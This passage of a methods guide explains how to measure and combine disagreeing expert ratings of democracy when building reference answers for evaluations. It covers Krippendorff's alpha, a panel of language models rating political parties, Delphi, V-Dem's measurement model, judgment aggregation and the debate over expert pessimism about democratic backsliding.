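Alpha also depends on which countries are in the set. If A had given the scores 2, 2, 3, 3 and B had given 3, 3, 4, 4, they would still differ by one point each time, but alpha would drop to 0.13 because the countries are so similar that scores paired at random would also differ little. An evaluator who covers only Western democracies should therefore expect a lower alpha than one who covers the world, even with equally careful raters.

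The evaluator also has to say which version of alpha they used. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four raters score 12 items. Alpha is 0.74 if all mismatches count equally, 0.82 if only the order of the scores matters, and 0.85 if the steps between scores are treated as equal. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people scored a chatbot's answers from 0 to 2 for correctness. They were unanimous on only 55.8% of the answers, but many of the splits were between 1 and 2. The version of alpha that uses the order of the scores was 0.69, higher than a form of kappa that counted all mismatches equally.

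*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) applies Krippendorff's usual thresholds to 46 models, treating an alpha of 0.80 or more as reliable and 0.67 to 0.79 as tentative. These thresholds suit tasks in which everyone who follows the same rules should reach the same answer. For a contested concept, a low alpha may accurately describe the experts' views. If an evaluator drops dissenting experts until alpha reaches 0.80, the data will no longer show a disagreement that still exists.

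### Nine language models rate political parties

Raters can also split deeply on particular questions even when alpha is high. Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, used language models to rate political parties in the Middle East and North Africa, a region that manifesto studies and expert surveys cover poorly. Nine models from eight American and Chinese laboratories rated 80 parties on up to 16 scales from −10 to +10, on topics such as economic policy and the role of religion in the state. Each model worked without seeing the others' scores.

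Alpha was 0.86 when the steps between scores were treated as equal and 0.87 when only their order was used, both well above the usual threshold. But agreement varied widely between scales. Two models typically differed by 1.3 points on a party's support for Palestinian rights, 3.2 on pan-Arabism and 4.0 on sectarian power-sharing, although only 11 parties had scores for power-sharing. The models agreed most on positions that parties state prominently and least on several of the regional questions that existing surveys neglect, which were the reason for the project.

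Gara also tested whether written definitions help. Gemini and Grok first rated parties using only the names of the two ends of each scale, and later rated them with full definitions. On the 187 ratings that both models completed both times, the correlation between their scores rose from 0.81 to 0.89 and the average gap fell from 2.81 to 2.50 points. For example, one model first gave Israel's Likud +4 for commitment to liberal democracy because it associated the scale with holding elections. It changed the score to −3 when given the full definition, which also covered how a party uses power. In a wider comparison of eight models, the gap narrowed similarly, from 2.43 to 2.12 points.

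Gara argues that an arbitrary definition would have moved the scores without bringing the models closer together. This fairly answers the charge that definitions just shift scores. However, a slanted definition could also lead raters to agree on a slanted answer, and Gara accepts that the experiment cannot rule this out. The gain in agreement shows that the models can follow a definition, but someone still has to justify the definition itself.

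The models disagreed most about Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that overthrew the Assad government and now governs Syria. On a scale from anti-regime to pro-regime, five models scored it −10 or −9 and four scored it between +7 and +8. Both groups of models described the same events, but the low scores measured its attitude to the regime it had overthrown and the high scores its attitude to the one it now runs. The average would be about −2, which fits neither attitude. The median would be −9, but it would jump to about +7 if one model changed sides. Gara publishes a range for such cases instead of an average or median.

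To find out how common this was, Gara had three language models classify the reasons for the 22 widest splits on the same scale. They attributed 64% to interpretation, mainly which regime the question meant or how to weigh the party's attitude to it. They attributed another 18% to conflicting facts and 18% to confusion about definitions. These shares are rough because the three models agreed on only 76% of their pairwise judgments and no person checked the classification independently.

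The study's main limitation is that no independent human experts have rated the parties. The only human scores are from Gara, who also wrote the scales. When one model rated some of the parties again from party documents and other cited sources, its new scores differed from its old ones by an average of 3.7 points across 117 ratings. The typical gap between one model and the rest of the panel was smaller, at 1.9 to 2.3 points. The nine models may therefore agree because they learned similar impressions from similar training data.

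A panel like this is therefore a poor source of reference answers for testing other language models, but it works well for a pilot. An evaluator can cheaply have several models rate every case, find the questions they disagree on and fix the wording before asking human experts.

### Working out why raters disagree

Earlier, Ana and Tomas disagreed about Marenia for four kinds of reason: facts, vague wording, definitions and values. An evaluator can often tell these apart by working through five steps:

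1. Plot the scores for each case before averaging them. Two clusters suggest two readings of the question, as with Hayat Tahrir al-Sham. A single stray score suggests a slip or a fact that only one expert knows. A gap that stays the same across countries and invented cases suggests a scale-use difference.
2. Ask every expert for written reasons, including those in the majority, who may have reached the same score by different routes.
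3. Rewrite the question to remove the ambiguity, or split it in two. If the experts relied on conflicting facts, look for a source that settles the matter and show it to all of them.
4. Have the experts rate the case again. If the budget allows, give the new question to a few people who never saw the old one.
5. Record what remains: every score from every round, the reasons, and each change in the wording.

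Suppose eight experts rate how free ordinary Marenians are to stand for election, from 0 to 4.

| Question | Scores | What the reasons reveal |
|---|---|---|
| How free are ordinary Marenians to stand? | 4, 4, 4, 3, 1, 1, 0, 0 | High scores rest on the law, which excludes nobody. Low scores rest on the deposit of three years' wages. |
| How far does the law let every adult stand? | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | The experts agree. |
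| How easily could an ordinary citizen afford to stand? | 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | One expert believes that the parties pay their candidates' deposits. |
| The same question, after everyone has seen the parties' accounts | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | Only the ruling party pays. The experts disagree about how much that helps ordinary citizens. |

An evaluator who stopped after the first question would have an average of 2.1, a score no expert gave or would defend. Splitting the question shows that most of the disagreement came from two meanings of "free". The accounts then corrected one expert's factual mistake. A smaller disagreement remains about whether people are free to stand if they need the ruling party's money, and it is partly about values. The evaluator should keep the range from 0 to 2, with the reasons for it, as the reference answer for the question about cost.

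Asking only about the law would be the easiest way to get agreement here. All eight experts would give Marenia a 4, but the results would no longer reflect the deposit. The ratings would be more reliable but less valid. After every rewrite, the evaluator should check that the questions together still cover the original definition.

Rewriting the instructions doesn't always clear up experts' misunderstandings. In one of the OECD's studies, computer scientists judged whether AI could answer questions from a test of adults' skills. Some considered only the given questions, while others treated the questions as samples of a much broader ability. For a later test, the organizers added examples and a description of what it measured. According to Baret and colleagues, the experts then understood the task better, but some misunderstandings remained until they met to discuss it.

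### Whether to let experts confer

V-Dem's experts work alone. They can ask V-Dem's staff about procedure but don't discuss their ratings with them, whereas Freedom House discusses ratings in review meetings. V-Dem treats the spread of its experts' independent answers as evidence of how uncertain each score is. It is also reluctant to remove unusual ratings. In more than ten years, it has discarded the work of fewer than a dozen experts, in cases where their answers looked careless and it could find no other explanation.

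If eight experts rate in isolation and only one knows that Marenia's ruling party pays its candidates' deposits, the other seven will never hear about it. They would hear about it in a meeting, but they might also give way to the most senior person in the room.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get the benefits of group discussion without its social pressure. Experts answer a questionnaire privately. An organizer sends them an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, often with the reasons behind them, and invites them to revise their own. After two or more rounds, the organizer combines the final answers, usually by averaging them.

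The results are encouraging for forecasts. A review of earlier studies, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found that Delphi groups beat simple averages of separate opinions in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, they won in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods. Researchers can score a forecast once the event has happened, but they cannot do this for a judgment about whether Marenia is democratic. If the experts' scores converge after a second round, the experts may have shared useful facts or just become uncomfortable about standing out.

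The OECD tried a modified Delphi method in most of its studies, with a private survey followed by a three-hour online meeting. The discussion often revealed broad agreement among experts whose scores had differed. Baret and colleagues report that the organizers then invited the experts to revise their scores, but none did, so the scores still differed even where the experts had agreed in discussion. An evaluator who wants second-round scores should collect them before the meeting ends, and only for the cases that split the panel.

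A variant called the policy Delphi suits contested concepts better. Hsu and Sandford explain in *The Delphi Technique* that it aims to bring out the strongest opposing views on an issue instead of a consensus. For Marenia, the organizer would ask the experts for the best case that the deposit restricts freedom and the best case that it doesn't, then send both to everyone.

For most evaluations, it is safest to collect private ratings first and keep them unchanged. The organizer can then circulate the facts and reasons without names or scores, so that nobody knows which view is in the majority, and ask for a second private rating. Any expert who changes a score should say why. The new score is preferable if the expert gives a reason like "I didn't know about the party's payments", but not if the expert changed it because most of the others seemed to disagree.

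## Combining divergent ratings

Even after a second round, an evaluator will usually have several different scores for the same country. Most expert surveys report the average. As with indices, averaging makes sense only if the raters judged the same thing.

### Mean, median and majority

Suppose two panels of six experts rate Marenia's elections from 0 (a sham) to 4 (free and fair).

| | Scores | Mean | Median | Most common score |
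|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panel | 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 and 4 tie |
| Second panel | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The experts on the second panel agree that the elections are partly free. On the first panel, three experts consider the elections a sham and three find nothing wrong with them. If the evaluator reports 2 for the first panel, a model that answers 2 gets full marks even though all six experts reject that answer, and a model that answers 4 loses marks even though three of them agree with it.

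The median, or middle score, is no better here because it falls halfway between 0 and 4. If a seventh expert gave a 4, the median would jump to 4, so the reference answer would depend on one person. A majority vote has the same weakness, and it also gives a 4–3 split the same result as a unanimous panel.

Lindstädt, Proksch and Slapin (2018), in *When Experts Disagree*, found a divided panel in the Chapel Hill Expert Survey. Asked to place France's National Front on economic policy from left (0) to right (10), experts used almost the whole scale, and most chose either about 2 to 3 or 8 to 10. The mean placed the party at centre-right, where the fewest experts had put it. Poland's Civic Platform had a similar mean, but its experts agreed that it was centre-right. Some experts may treat a far-right party's economic populism as right-wing, while others may call it left-wing because it involves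 subsidies and state intervention.

When the scores form a single cluster, the choice between mean and median depends on which mistakes are likely. Suppose a country deserves a 4, the top of the scale, and four of its five experts give it a 4 but one mistakenly gives it a 2. The mean is 3.6 and the median is 4. At the top of a scale, mistakes can only lower the score, so averaging doesn't cancel them out.

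To measure this effect, Lindstädt and colleagues simulated ratings of 100 parties whose true positions they had set. The mean was consistently biased, and adding experts reduced the noise but not the bias. The median recovered the true pattern almost perfectly. In the Chapel Hill data, replacing the mean with the median or the most common score changed the order of at least two parties in 20% to 50% of countries, depending on the year and topic.

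The median's drawback is that a lone expert who is right has little effect on it. If five experts rate press freedom in Marenia 3, 3, 3, 3 and 0, the median is 3 even if only the last expert knows about the four closed newspapers.

Lindstädt and colleagues also simulated experts who saw some parties in mirror image, so that an 8 looked like a 2. The median again did better than the mean. But to score the results, they had to treat the majority's reading as the truth, although they grant of the two readings that "neither is wrong". The median therefore follows the majority's reading more closely, but this gives no reason to prefer that reading.

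### How V-Dem corrects for strict raters

A country's mean or median score can be low because the country did badly or because its raters are strict. V-Dem tries to separate the two with a measurement model, which estimates an underlying value from several raters' scores and allows for how each rater uses the scale. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) describe it in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*. The model is an ordinal item response model, where "ordinal" means that the scores have an order but not necessarily equal steps between them.

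1. For each question, a country has an underlying value on a continuous scale, where 0 is about average.
2. Each rater perceives this value with some error. Reliable raters make smaller errors.
3. Each rater has thresholds that divide the continuous scale into scores. Five possible scores need four thresholds. A strict rater's thresholds are higher, so a country must do better to get the same score.
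4. The model estimates the values, thresholds and error sizes together, from the pattern of everyone's ratings.

The probability that a rater gives a particular score is:

Probability = F((upper threshold − underlying value) ÷ typical error) − F((lower threshold − underlying value) ÷ typical error)

F(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

Suppose Marenia's five experts all rate its press freedom 2, while Corland's five experts all rate theirs 3. Both groups also rate the same three invented cases. Marenia's experts give these cases 1, 2 and 3, and Corland's give them 2, 3 and 4. Marenia's experts therefore seem to be one step stricter, and their thresholds might look like this:

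| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corland's experts | below −1.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | above 1.5 |
| Marenia's experts | below −0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | above 2.5 |

A 2 from Marenia's experts covers the same range on the underlying scale as a 3 from Corland's. If a country's underlying value is 1.0 and a rater's typical error is 1, one of Corland's experts gives it a 3 with probability F(0.5) − F(−0.5) = 0.38, and one of Marenia's gives it a 2 with the same probability. If the typical error were 0.5, both probabilities would be F(1) − F(−1) = 0.68.

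The model then combines what the raters perceived:

Estimate = (starting value + sum of each rater's weight × perceived value) ÷ (1 + sum of the weights)

More reliable raters have larger weights. Each country's starting value is its average score, weighted by the experts' stated confidence and rescaled so that the average case is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the average score across all cases is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, Marenia starts at 0 and Corland at 1.

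For simplicity, suppose that all ten experts perceived a value of 1.0, the middle of the stretch they chose, and that each has a weight of 1:

- Marenia: (0 + 5 × 1.0) ÷ (1 + 5) = 0.83
- Corland: (1 + 5 × 1.0) ÷ (1 + 5) = 1.00

The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.17 but doesn't disappear, because the starting values still include the strict scores. V-Dem also assumes that experts' thresholds differ only moderately, so its model would estimate a shift this large only with strong evidence from shared cases.

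The same formula limits the influence of unreliable raters. If a sixth expert perceived Corland at −2 and had a weight of 1, Corland's estimate would fall to 0.57 with the same starting value. If that expert's ratings had followed a different pattern from everyone else's across many cases, the weight might be only 0.1, and the estimate would fall to 0.95.

### What links raters in different countries

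The correction for Marenia depended on cases that both groups had rated. V-Dem gets such shared cases from invented cases and from experts who cover a second country over many years. It has also used about 350 experts who rated several countries, 5.5 on average, mostly for a single year. It uses these extra ratings to estimate the experts' thresholds but leaves them out of the countries' scores, because including them could make a score jump in that one year.

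The model also assumes that experts on the same country tend to have similar thresholds. So if one of Marenia's experts also rates Corland, that rating is some evidence of how Marenia's other experts use the scale, though weaker evidence than their own ratings of Corland would be.

V-Dem has direct evidence that groups of experts can use the scale differently. Its historical experts, who cover the years before 1900, also rated 1900 to 1920, as did other experts. Many historical experts gave higher scores for the same countries and years, probably because they were comparing those years with the harsher 19th century. V-Dem adjusts the starting values by the average difference.

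Starting values matter most where there are few links. When V-Dem tried starting every country at 0, the model pulled some northern European countries towards the middle of the scale, although their experts had given them perfect scores. The Netherlands' estimate for freedom from political killings fell in 2013 and 2014, the only period in which all its experts agreed that there had been none. V-Dem also tried starting each year from the previous year's value. This raised Germany's estimates for the Holocaust years well above the lowest level, although every expert had given those years the lowest rating. An evaluator who builds a model should therefore check its results against cases where all the experts agreed.

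Repeated ratings can also make experts look more reliable than they are. If five experts give a country a 4 for each of 70 years, they may have made one judgement each rather than 70. When no expert changes a score during a period, V-Dem counts that period as a single observation, which keeps its intervals from becoming too narrow.

Even with these links, Pemstein and colleagues cannot rule out problems in comparing countries. Depending on the question, one to three countries have no shared ratings linking their experts to the rest of the data. The model also "largely assumes away" any consistent bias that different thresholds cannot explain.

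### When the model beats the mean

Nobody can check V-Dem's estimates against a country's true level of freedom, so Marquardt and Pemstein (2017), in *IRT models for expert-coded panel data*, simulated data with known true values. They based the simulations on V-Dem's question about political killings and kept the real pattern of which experts had rated which countries. They generated ratings under 21 combinations of assumptions about how much experts' thresholds and reliability differed, then compared six models with the plain average.

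| Simulated experts | Result |
|---|---|
| Differ little or moderately in reliability, with no large differences in thresholds | The full model does about as well as the mean |
| Differ greatly in reliability, with thresholds that vary without a consistent direction | The full model beats the mean and all the simpler models |
| Some are much stricter than others across the whole scale | A simpler model that moves all of a rater's thresholds by the same amount often does best |

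The full model estimates each rater's reliability and each threshold separately, as V-Dem's does. Marquardt and Pemstein conclude that models of this kind do no worse than the mean and sometimes much better. Pemstein and colleagues cite later simulations in which V-Dem's model usually matched or beat the alternatives other researchers proposed, including the median.

On V-Dem's real ratings of political killings, the choice of method made less difference to the estimates than to their uncertainty. The six models' results correlated with one another at 0.89 to 0.99. But for many years in Russia and Turkey, the 95% interval around the plain average covered the entire scale, while the models that allowed for raters' reliability produced much narrower intervals for Russia.

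A narrower interval is an improvement only if the model has removed mistakes and differences in scale use. Marquardt and Pemstein's simulations give every case one true value, so they cannot show what happens when experts disagree about the concept itself.

For a small project, the model is worth using if many raters score the same cases, real or invented. Otherwise, it would be better for the evaluator to publish the individual scores with a median and warn readers not to compare countries.

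### Finding an answer key in the ratings

*Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise* (Martini and Sprenger, 2015) surveys several models that give more weight to accurate raters. An evaluator without an answer key cannot measure accuracy directly, but two other well-known methods infer it from agreement among raters.

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published theirs in 1979 for problems such as several doctors classifying the same patients. For yes-or-no ratings of countries, it works as follows:

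1. Take the majority's answer for each country as a first guess at the truth.
2. Use these answers to estimate how often each rater says "no" when the truth is "yes", and "yes" when it is "no".
3. Work out each country's answer again, giving less weight to raters who seem to make more errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

This can improve on a majority vote. If three careless raters outvote two careful ones on a few countries, the careful raters' ratings may still prevail because those raters did better on all the other countries.

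Cultural consensus theory comes from anthropology. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder introduced it in *Culture as Consensus* (1986) for researchers who didn't know the answers to their own questions, such as which illnesses a community regards as contagious. The theory assumes that people who know an answer give it and that everyone else guesses. For yes-or-no questions without a general tendency to guess "yes" or "no", this means:

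First person's competence × second person's competence = 2 × share of questions on which they agree − 1

Competence is the share of answers that a person knows. Suppose A and B agree on 82% of the questions, while C agrees with each of them on 74%. By the equation, the product of two people's competences is 0.64 for A and B, and 0.48 for each pair that includes C. Only competences of 0.8 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.6 for C fit all three results. The researcher can therefore give C's answers less weight without an answer key.

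Both methods, like V-Dem's model, assume that each question has one right answer. This is often reasonable for the anthropologists because they want to know what a community believes. Even so, they check whether the pattern of agreement fits a single set of answers, and later versions of the theory allow for several sets. A panel split into two equal camps will usually fail the check, but a lone dissenter probably won't affect the result much.

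### When a principled minority looks unreliable

Suppose Ana and three experts count a country as a democracy if its elections are fair. Tomas also requires that citizens govern their own towns. All five apply their definitions correctly to 100 countries.

| Countries | Ana and her three allies | Tomas |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with fair elections and local self-government | Yes | Yes |
| 30 with fair elections only, like Marenia | Yes | No |
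| 40 with neither | No | No |

Dawid and Skene's method starts from the majority's answers, so it counts 60 democracies. Tomas appears to have missed 30 of them, an error rate of 50%, while the other four appear to have made no errors. The method therefore gives his "no" little weight and classifies Marenia as a democracy with high confidence.

If the panel had instead consisted of Ana, Tomas and three experts who agreed with Tomas, the method would have counted 30 democracies. Ana would appear to have wrongly said "yes" to 30 of the other 70 countries, an error rate of 43%. The facts about the countries would be the same and all five experts would still be consistent, but the answer would change for 30 countries because the evaluator recruited different people.

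V-Dem's model would treat Tomas somewhat better. Since he says "yes" to fewer countries than Ana, it could infer that he is strict and raise his threshold. But suppose he also thinks that some countries without fair elections are more democratic than Marenia because their citizens run their own towns. Changing his threshold can't make his ranking match Ana's, so the model would count much of the difference as error and reduce his weight.

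Coppedge and colleagues consider it an advantage that experts who consistently diverge from the others have less influence. This is one reason V-Dem can keep unusual ratings instead of deleting them. They are right about careless experts. But Marquardt and Pemstein note that the method assumes the average expert is unbiased once the model has corrected for differences in how experts use the scale, and that it may treat a consistent difference as random error.

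One of V-Dem's experts on Canada reported occasional political killings until the 1960s, while all the others reported none since 1900. Marquardt and Pemstein take this as evidence that experts differ in reliability. The expert may have been careless, or may have counted deaths that the others did not consider political, and we can't tell which without knowing the expert's reasons.

V-Dem's narrow questions reduce this danger. An evaluator who uses a model on a broad question should compare the definitions used by the raters with the lowest weights. If those raters share a definition that most of the panel rejects, the evaluator should run the model separately for each definition.

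### Majorities that contradict themselves

Even experts who share a definition can produce a contradictory result. For example, three judges might agree that a country is a democracy if and only if it has clean elections and a free press, but disagree about whether one country meets these conditions.

| | Clean elections? | Free press? | Democracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
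| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

Each judge is consistent, but taking the majority answer to each question gives the contradictory result that the country meets both conditions for democracy and is not a democracy. Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts, where judges may vote on whether a contract existed, whether the defendant broke it and whether the defendant is liable.

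Majorities can even accept every condition for a conclusion that all the judges reject. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, describe three employees who will give up a pay rise for a safety measure only if three conditions hold. Each thinks a different condition fails, so each condition has 2–1 support, but nobody supports the sacrifice. Similarly, if democracy also required independent courts, majorities could find that a country met all three conditions while every judge denied that it was a democracy.

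List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can avoid such problems in general. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, sets out the four conditions that a rule cannot always satisfy together:

- It works for every possible combination of consistent individual views.
- The group answers every question and never contradicts itself.
- The group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.
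- Every member counts equally.

The theorem applies when two or more people judge at least two separate statements and another that combines them, for example with "and" or "or". *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin, 2018) describes it as the first of many such results.

The evaluator therefore has to give something up:

| Method | What the group gives up | Result for the country |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the conditions and derive the verdict | Treating every question in the same way | A democracy |
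| Vote only on the verdict | Answers about the conditions | Not a democracy |
| Accept only what more than two-thirds support | An answer to every question | No answer to any of the three |
| Let one expert decide | Equal weight | Whatever that expert thinks |

The third method avoids this contradiction because any three statements that each have more than two-thirds support must share at least one supporter. If the three contradicted one another, that person would hold contradictory views, which the theorem assumes no one does.

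The remaining way to avoid inconsistent majorities is to limit which combinations of views can occur. List (2002) proved in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that majorities stay consistent if the members can stand in a line so that, on every question, all those who say "yes" are on one side and all those who say "no" are on the other. Judges who differed only in strictness could form such a line, because a strict judge would reject everything that a lenient one rejected. The three judges in the example cannot, because they find fault with different things.

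Replacing votes with scores doesn't remove the choice between averaging across judges first and combining the conditions first. If "yes" is 1 and "no" is 0, each condition averages 0.67, and multiplying the two averages gives 0.44. Multiplying each judge's own scores first gives 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.33.

V-Dem in effect uses the first method, because it estimates each indicator before combining them into an index. This is usually the best method for reference answers too, since other people can check the finding on each condition and see which condition decided the verdict. But the evaluator should also ask the experts for their overall verdicts. If most of them reject the verdict that follows from the conditions, the evaluator should record that, and the case is a poor item for a yes-or-no test.

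### Choosing what to publish

The evaluator should use the experts' reasons as well as their scores to decide what the reference answer should look like. The first row of this table that fits the case gives the rule:

| What the scores and reasons show | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Experts used different definitions and reached different answers | Two answers (or more), each with its definition |
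| Experts relied on conflicting facts that nobody can settle | A distribution, with the disputed fact, and no single right answer |
| Experts shared a definition and the facts but still formed separate clusters | A distribution of the individual scores, with the reasons |
| Experts formed one cluster, but its scores would lead to different answers to the question | A range that covers the defensible scores |
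| Experts formed one cluster, and any plausible score would lead to the same answer | One value, with its interval |

Whether one value is enough depends on the question. The interval for America's electoral score is well above V-Dem's cut-off for democracy, but it would not settle a question with a cut-off of 0.75. For a test that asks which of two countries is freer, Pemstein and colleagues suggest the rule of thumb that a difference is probably real if the two 68% intervals don't overlap. If the intervals are equally wide and just touch, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the probability that the higher-scoring country is truly higher is about 92%, so an evaluator who wants 95% needs a larger gap.

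Using the full set of estimates is more exact. V-Dem publishes 1,800 simulated values for each score, so an evaluator can count how often one country scores above the other.

A single published number can hide the same problem as the mean of the first panel. V-Dem also converts its estimates back to the original scale. A country with a 90% chance of belonging in category 4 and a 10% chance of category 3 gets a converted score of 3.9. A country with a 50% chance of category 0 and a 50% chance of category 4 would get 2.0, the same score as a country that certainly belongs in category 2. An evaluator whose question depends on the category should therefore publish the probability of each category.

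A report should give a small panel's distribution of ratings as counts. "Three of six experts gave a 0" is accurate, but "50% of experts give it a 0" suggests that all experts were surveyed. Lindstädt and colleagues point out that expert surveys don't draw experts at random from a larger population, so the shares describe only the panel. An evaluator can still score a model's answers against such a distribution.

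Under this rule, the scores 0, 0, 0, 4, 4 and 4 could lead to different reference answers. If three experts gave a 4 for how honestly officials counted the votes and three gave a 0 for how easily ordinary citizens could stand for office, the evaluator should publish a separate score for each. If all six rated the count, but three believed that officials had stuffed the ballot boxes, the evaluator should look for the tallies from individual polling stations. If those no longer exist, the reference answer should report all six scores and explain that the experts disagree about whether there was fraud, which remains unproven.

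## When expert consensus can count as the truth

An evaluator can fairly treat the experts' shared rating as the correct answer only if their agreement is good evidence about the country they rated. If all six experts had given Marenia's elections a 4 just because they read the same newspapers or shared the same politics, it would be unfair to mark down a model that answered 2.

### Condorcet's theorem

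The usual argument for deferring to experts has three premises:

- They know more about the question than other people do.
- They make their mistakes independently.
- The question has an answer.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 how much follows if all three are true. Suppose five judges answer a yes-or-no question, each has a 70% chance of being right, and one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

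Probability = (10 × 0.7³ × 0.3²) + (5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

| | One judge | Five judges | 25 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each is right 70% of the time, independently | 70% | 84% | 98% |
| Each is right 40% of the time, independently | 40% | 32% | 15% |
| Each is right 70% of the time, but the same news stories mislead them all | 70% | 78% | 80% |

A large group of moderately well-informed people can be almost infallible. But if each person is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger group does worse.

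In the last row, 20% of the questions are each the subject of a misleading story that has circulated. Each judge is right 10% of the time on those questions and 85% of the time on the rest. Adding judges cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 80%, because nearly all of them believe the same stories. Averaging does not remove shared errors either. If every expert rates Marenia half a point too low, the average of a thousand experts is also half a point too low.

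### Do experts know more?

Bright Line Watch, a group of American political scientists, regularly asks political scientists at American universities and members of the public to rate democracy from 0 to 100. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, 2024) compared the two groups' ratings of more than a dozen countries. Both groups put North Korea last and Canada first, but the experts' averages ran from 2 to 84 and the public's only from 18 to 59. The experts also agreed more closely with one another. We would expect this pattern if the experts knew more, but a shared prejudice could also produce it.

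Forecasts are a better test because we can eventually see whether they were right. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little checked Bright Line Watch experts' forecasts of 69 possible events that would be bad for American democracy, such as election disputes that kill more than ten people. On average, the experts gave these events a 45% chance, but only 22% happened.

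Little scored each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

| Forecast | Average score |
|---|---|
| Individual experts | 0.20 |
| Median expert | 0.17 |
| Individual experts, adjusted for past pessimism | 0.14 |
| Median expert, adjusted for past pessimism | 0.10 |

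Someone who knew only that 22% of such events happen could have given each one a 22% chance and matched the median expert's score of 0.17. The experts were much better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Of the 16 events to which the median expert gave more than a 75% chance, 13 happened, compared with one of the 40 given less than 50%. The scores reflected this ability once Little corrected for the experts' general pessimism. He appears to have fitted the correction to the same events he scored, so it would probably help less with new ones.

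Specialists in American politics were the least pessimistic and most accurate group, which supports V-Dem's practice of recruiting people who know the country. The experts who rated American democracy lowest made the worst forecasts, only slightly better than always answering 50%.

### Do they err independently?

Each event had an average of 254 forecasts, so independent mistakes would have almost entirely cancelled out. Taking the median still left most of the error because the experts were too pessimistic as a group.

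A shared bias does less harm if it stays the same. Suppose Marenia deserves a 3 in both 2015 and 2025, and its experts rate it 0.2 too low in both years. The scores are wrong, but they correctly show no change. If the experts have become gloomier and are 0.5 too low by 2025, the scores fall from 2.8 to 2.5 although nothing has happened in Marenia. In general:

Change in score = real change + change in the shared bias

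V-Dem's measurement model can't remove this kind of error. If all of a country's experts become stricter together, the result looks like a decline.

### Is democracy declining, or are experts gloomier?

During the 2010s, V-Dem and Freedom House both reported that democracy was declining around the world. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) asked whether experts' growing pessimism could explain some of the reported decline. They collected indicators that need little judgement, reasoning that if leaders everywhere were undermining democracy, they should be winning elections more often and by larger margins.

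| Indicator | Trend |
|---|---|
| How often ruling parties lose elections | No clear change since about 2000 |
| Winners' share of votes and seats | Lower, if anything |
| Legal opposition parties and a choice on the ballot | Rose in the 1990s, then stable |
| Leaders who try to evade term limits | 60 attempts on 234 occasions from 2000 to 2018, with no clear trend |
| Journalists in jail | Rising since about 2000 |
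| Journalists murdered | Falling since about 2008 |

Little and Meng combined 12 indicators into a summary index, leaving out the figures on journalists and term-limit evasion. The index kept rising slowly after 2000, while the expert-coded indices slipped. When they weighted countries by population, their index also fell from about 2018, but most of that fall disappeared when India and China were excluded.

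They offered two explanations for the gap. Experts may have become harsher as the news filled with stories about democratic decline, or leaders may have switched to subtler methods that simple indicators miss. They thought harsher judgment explained at least part of the gap, because leaders who had become better at subtle cheating should be winning more elections. But they acknowledged that unpopular governments might be cheating more just to win as often as before.

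Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024), including V-Dem's director, Staffan Lindberg, defended the work that Little and Meng had criticized in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They mainly object that Little and Meng measured something else, because recent decline has mostly affected the media, civil society and the courts, while the simple indicators mostly concern elections. Gorokhovskaia (2024), in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, explains the gap between those indicators and Freedom House's scores the same way.

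Knutsen and colleagues also show that the summary index produces absurd results for individual countries. China scores a perfect 1.00 from 1982 to 2017, a period that includes the Tiananmen Square massacre, because only four indicators cover it and all four are easy to satisfy. Turkey gets its highest score in 1980, the year of a military coup. Little and Meng had warned readers not to use the index for single countries, which is a fair defence of these scores. But the warning doesn't address a related complaint that V-Dem was more likely to record a decline in country-years with missing data, so leaving them out could hide a real trend.

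They then looked for signs of gloom in V-Dem's own data:

- Between 2012 and 2022, 32 countries clearly declined on the Electoral Democracy Index, 11 clearly improved and more than 100 did neither. General gloom should have lowered scores more evenly.
- V-Dem lets experts revise their old ratings. Between the 2019 and 2023 versions of the data, fewer than 1.4% of experts revised their earlier scores on any of the 23 expert-coded indicators behind the index, and the revisions weren't consistently downward.
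- Countries' scores were no more likely than in the past to move together from one year to the next.

These results count against the idea that all experts now rate everything lower. They are weaker evidence against pessimism that mostly affects vague questions or countries already in the news. The revision test is the least convincing of the three, because an expert who has become stricter but never revises old ratings produces exactly the false decline that Little and Meng describe.

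Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues checked whether V-Dem attracts unusually pessimistic people. Political scientists whom V-Dem had invited to rate countries gave higher democracy scores than those it had not invited for 12 of 13 countries, and those willing to take part gave higher scores than those who were unwilling for all 13. V-Dem's recruits therefore seem no more pessimistic than other political scientists, but this comparison cannot show whether the profession as a whole has become too pessimistic.

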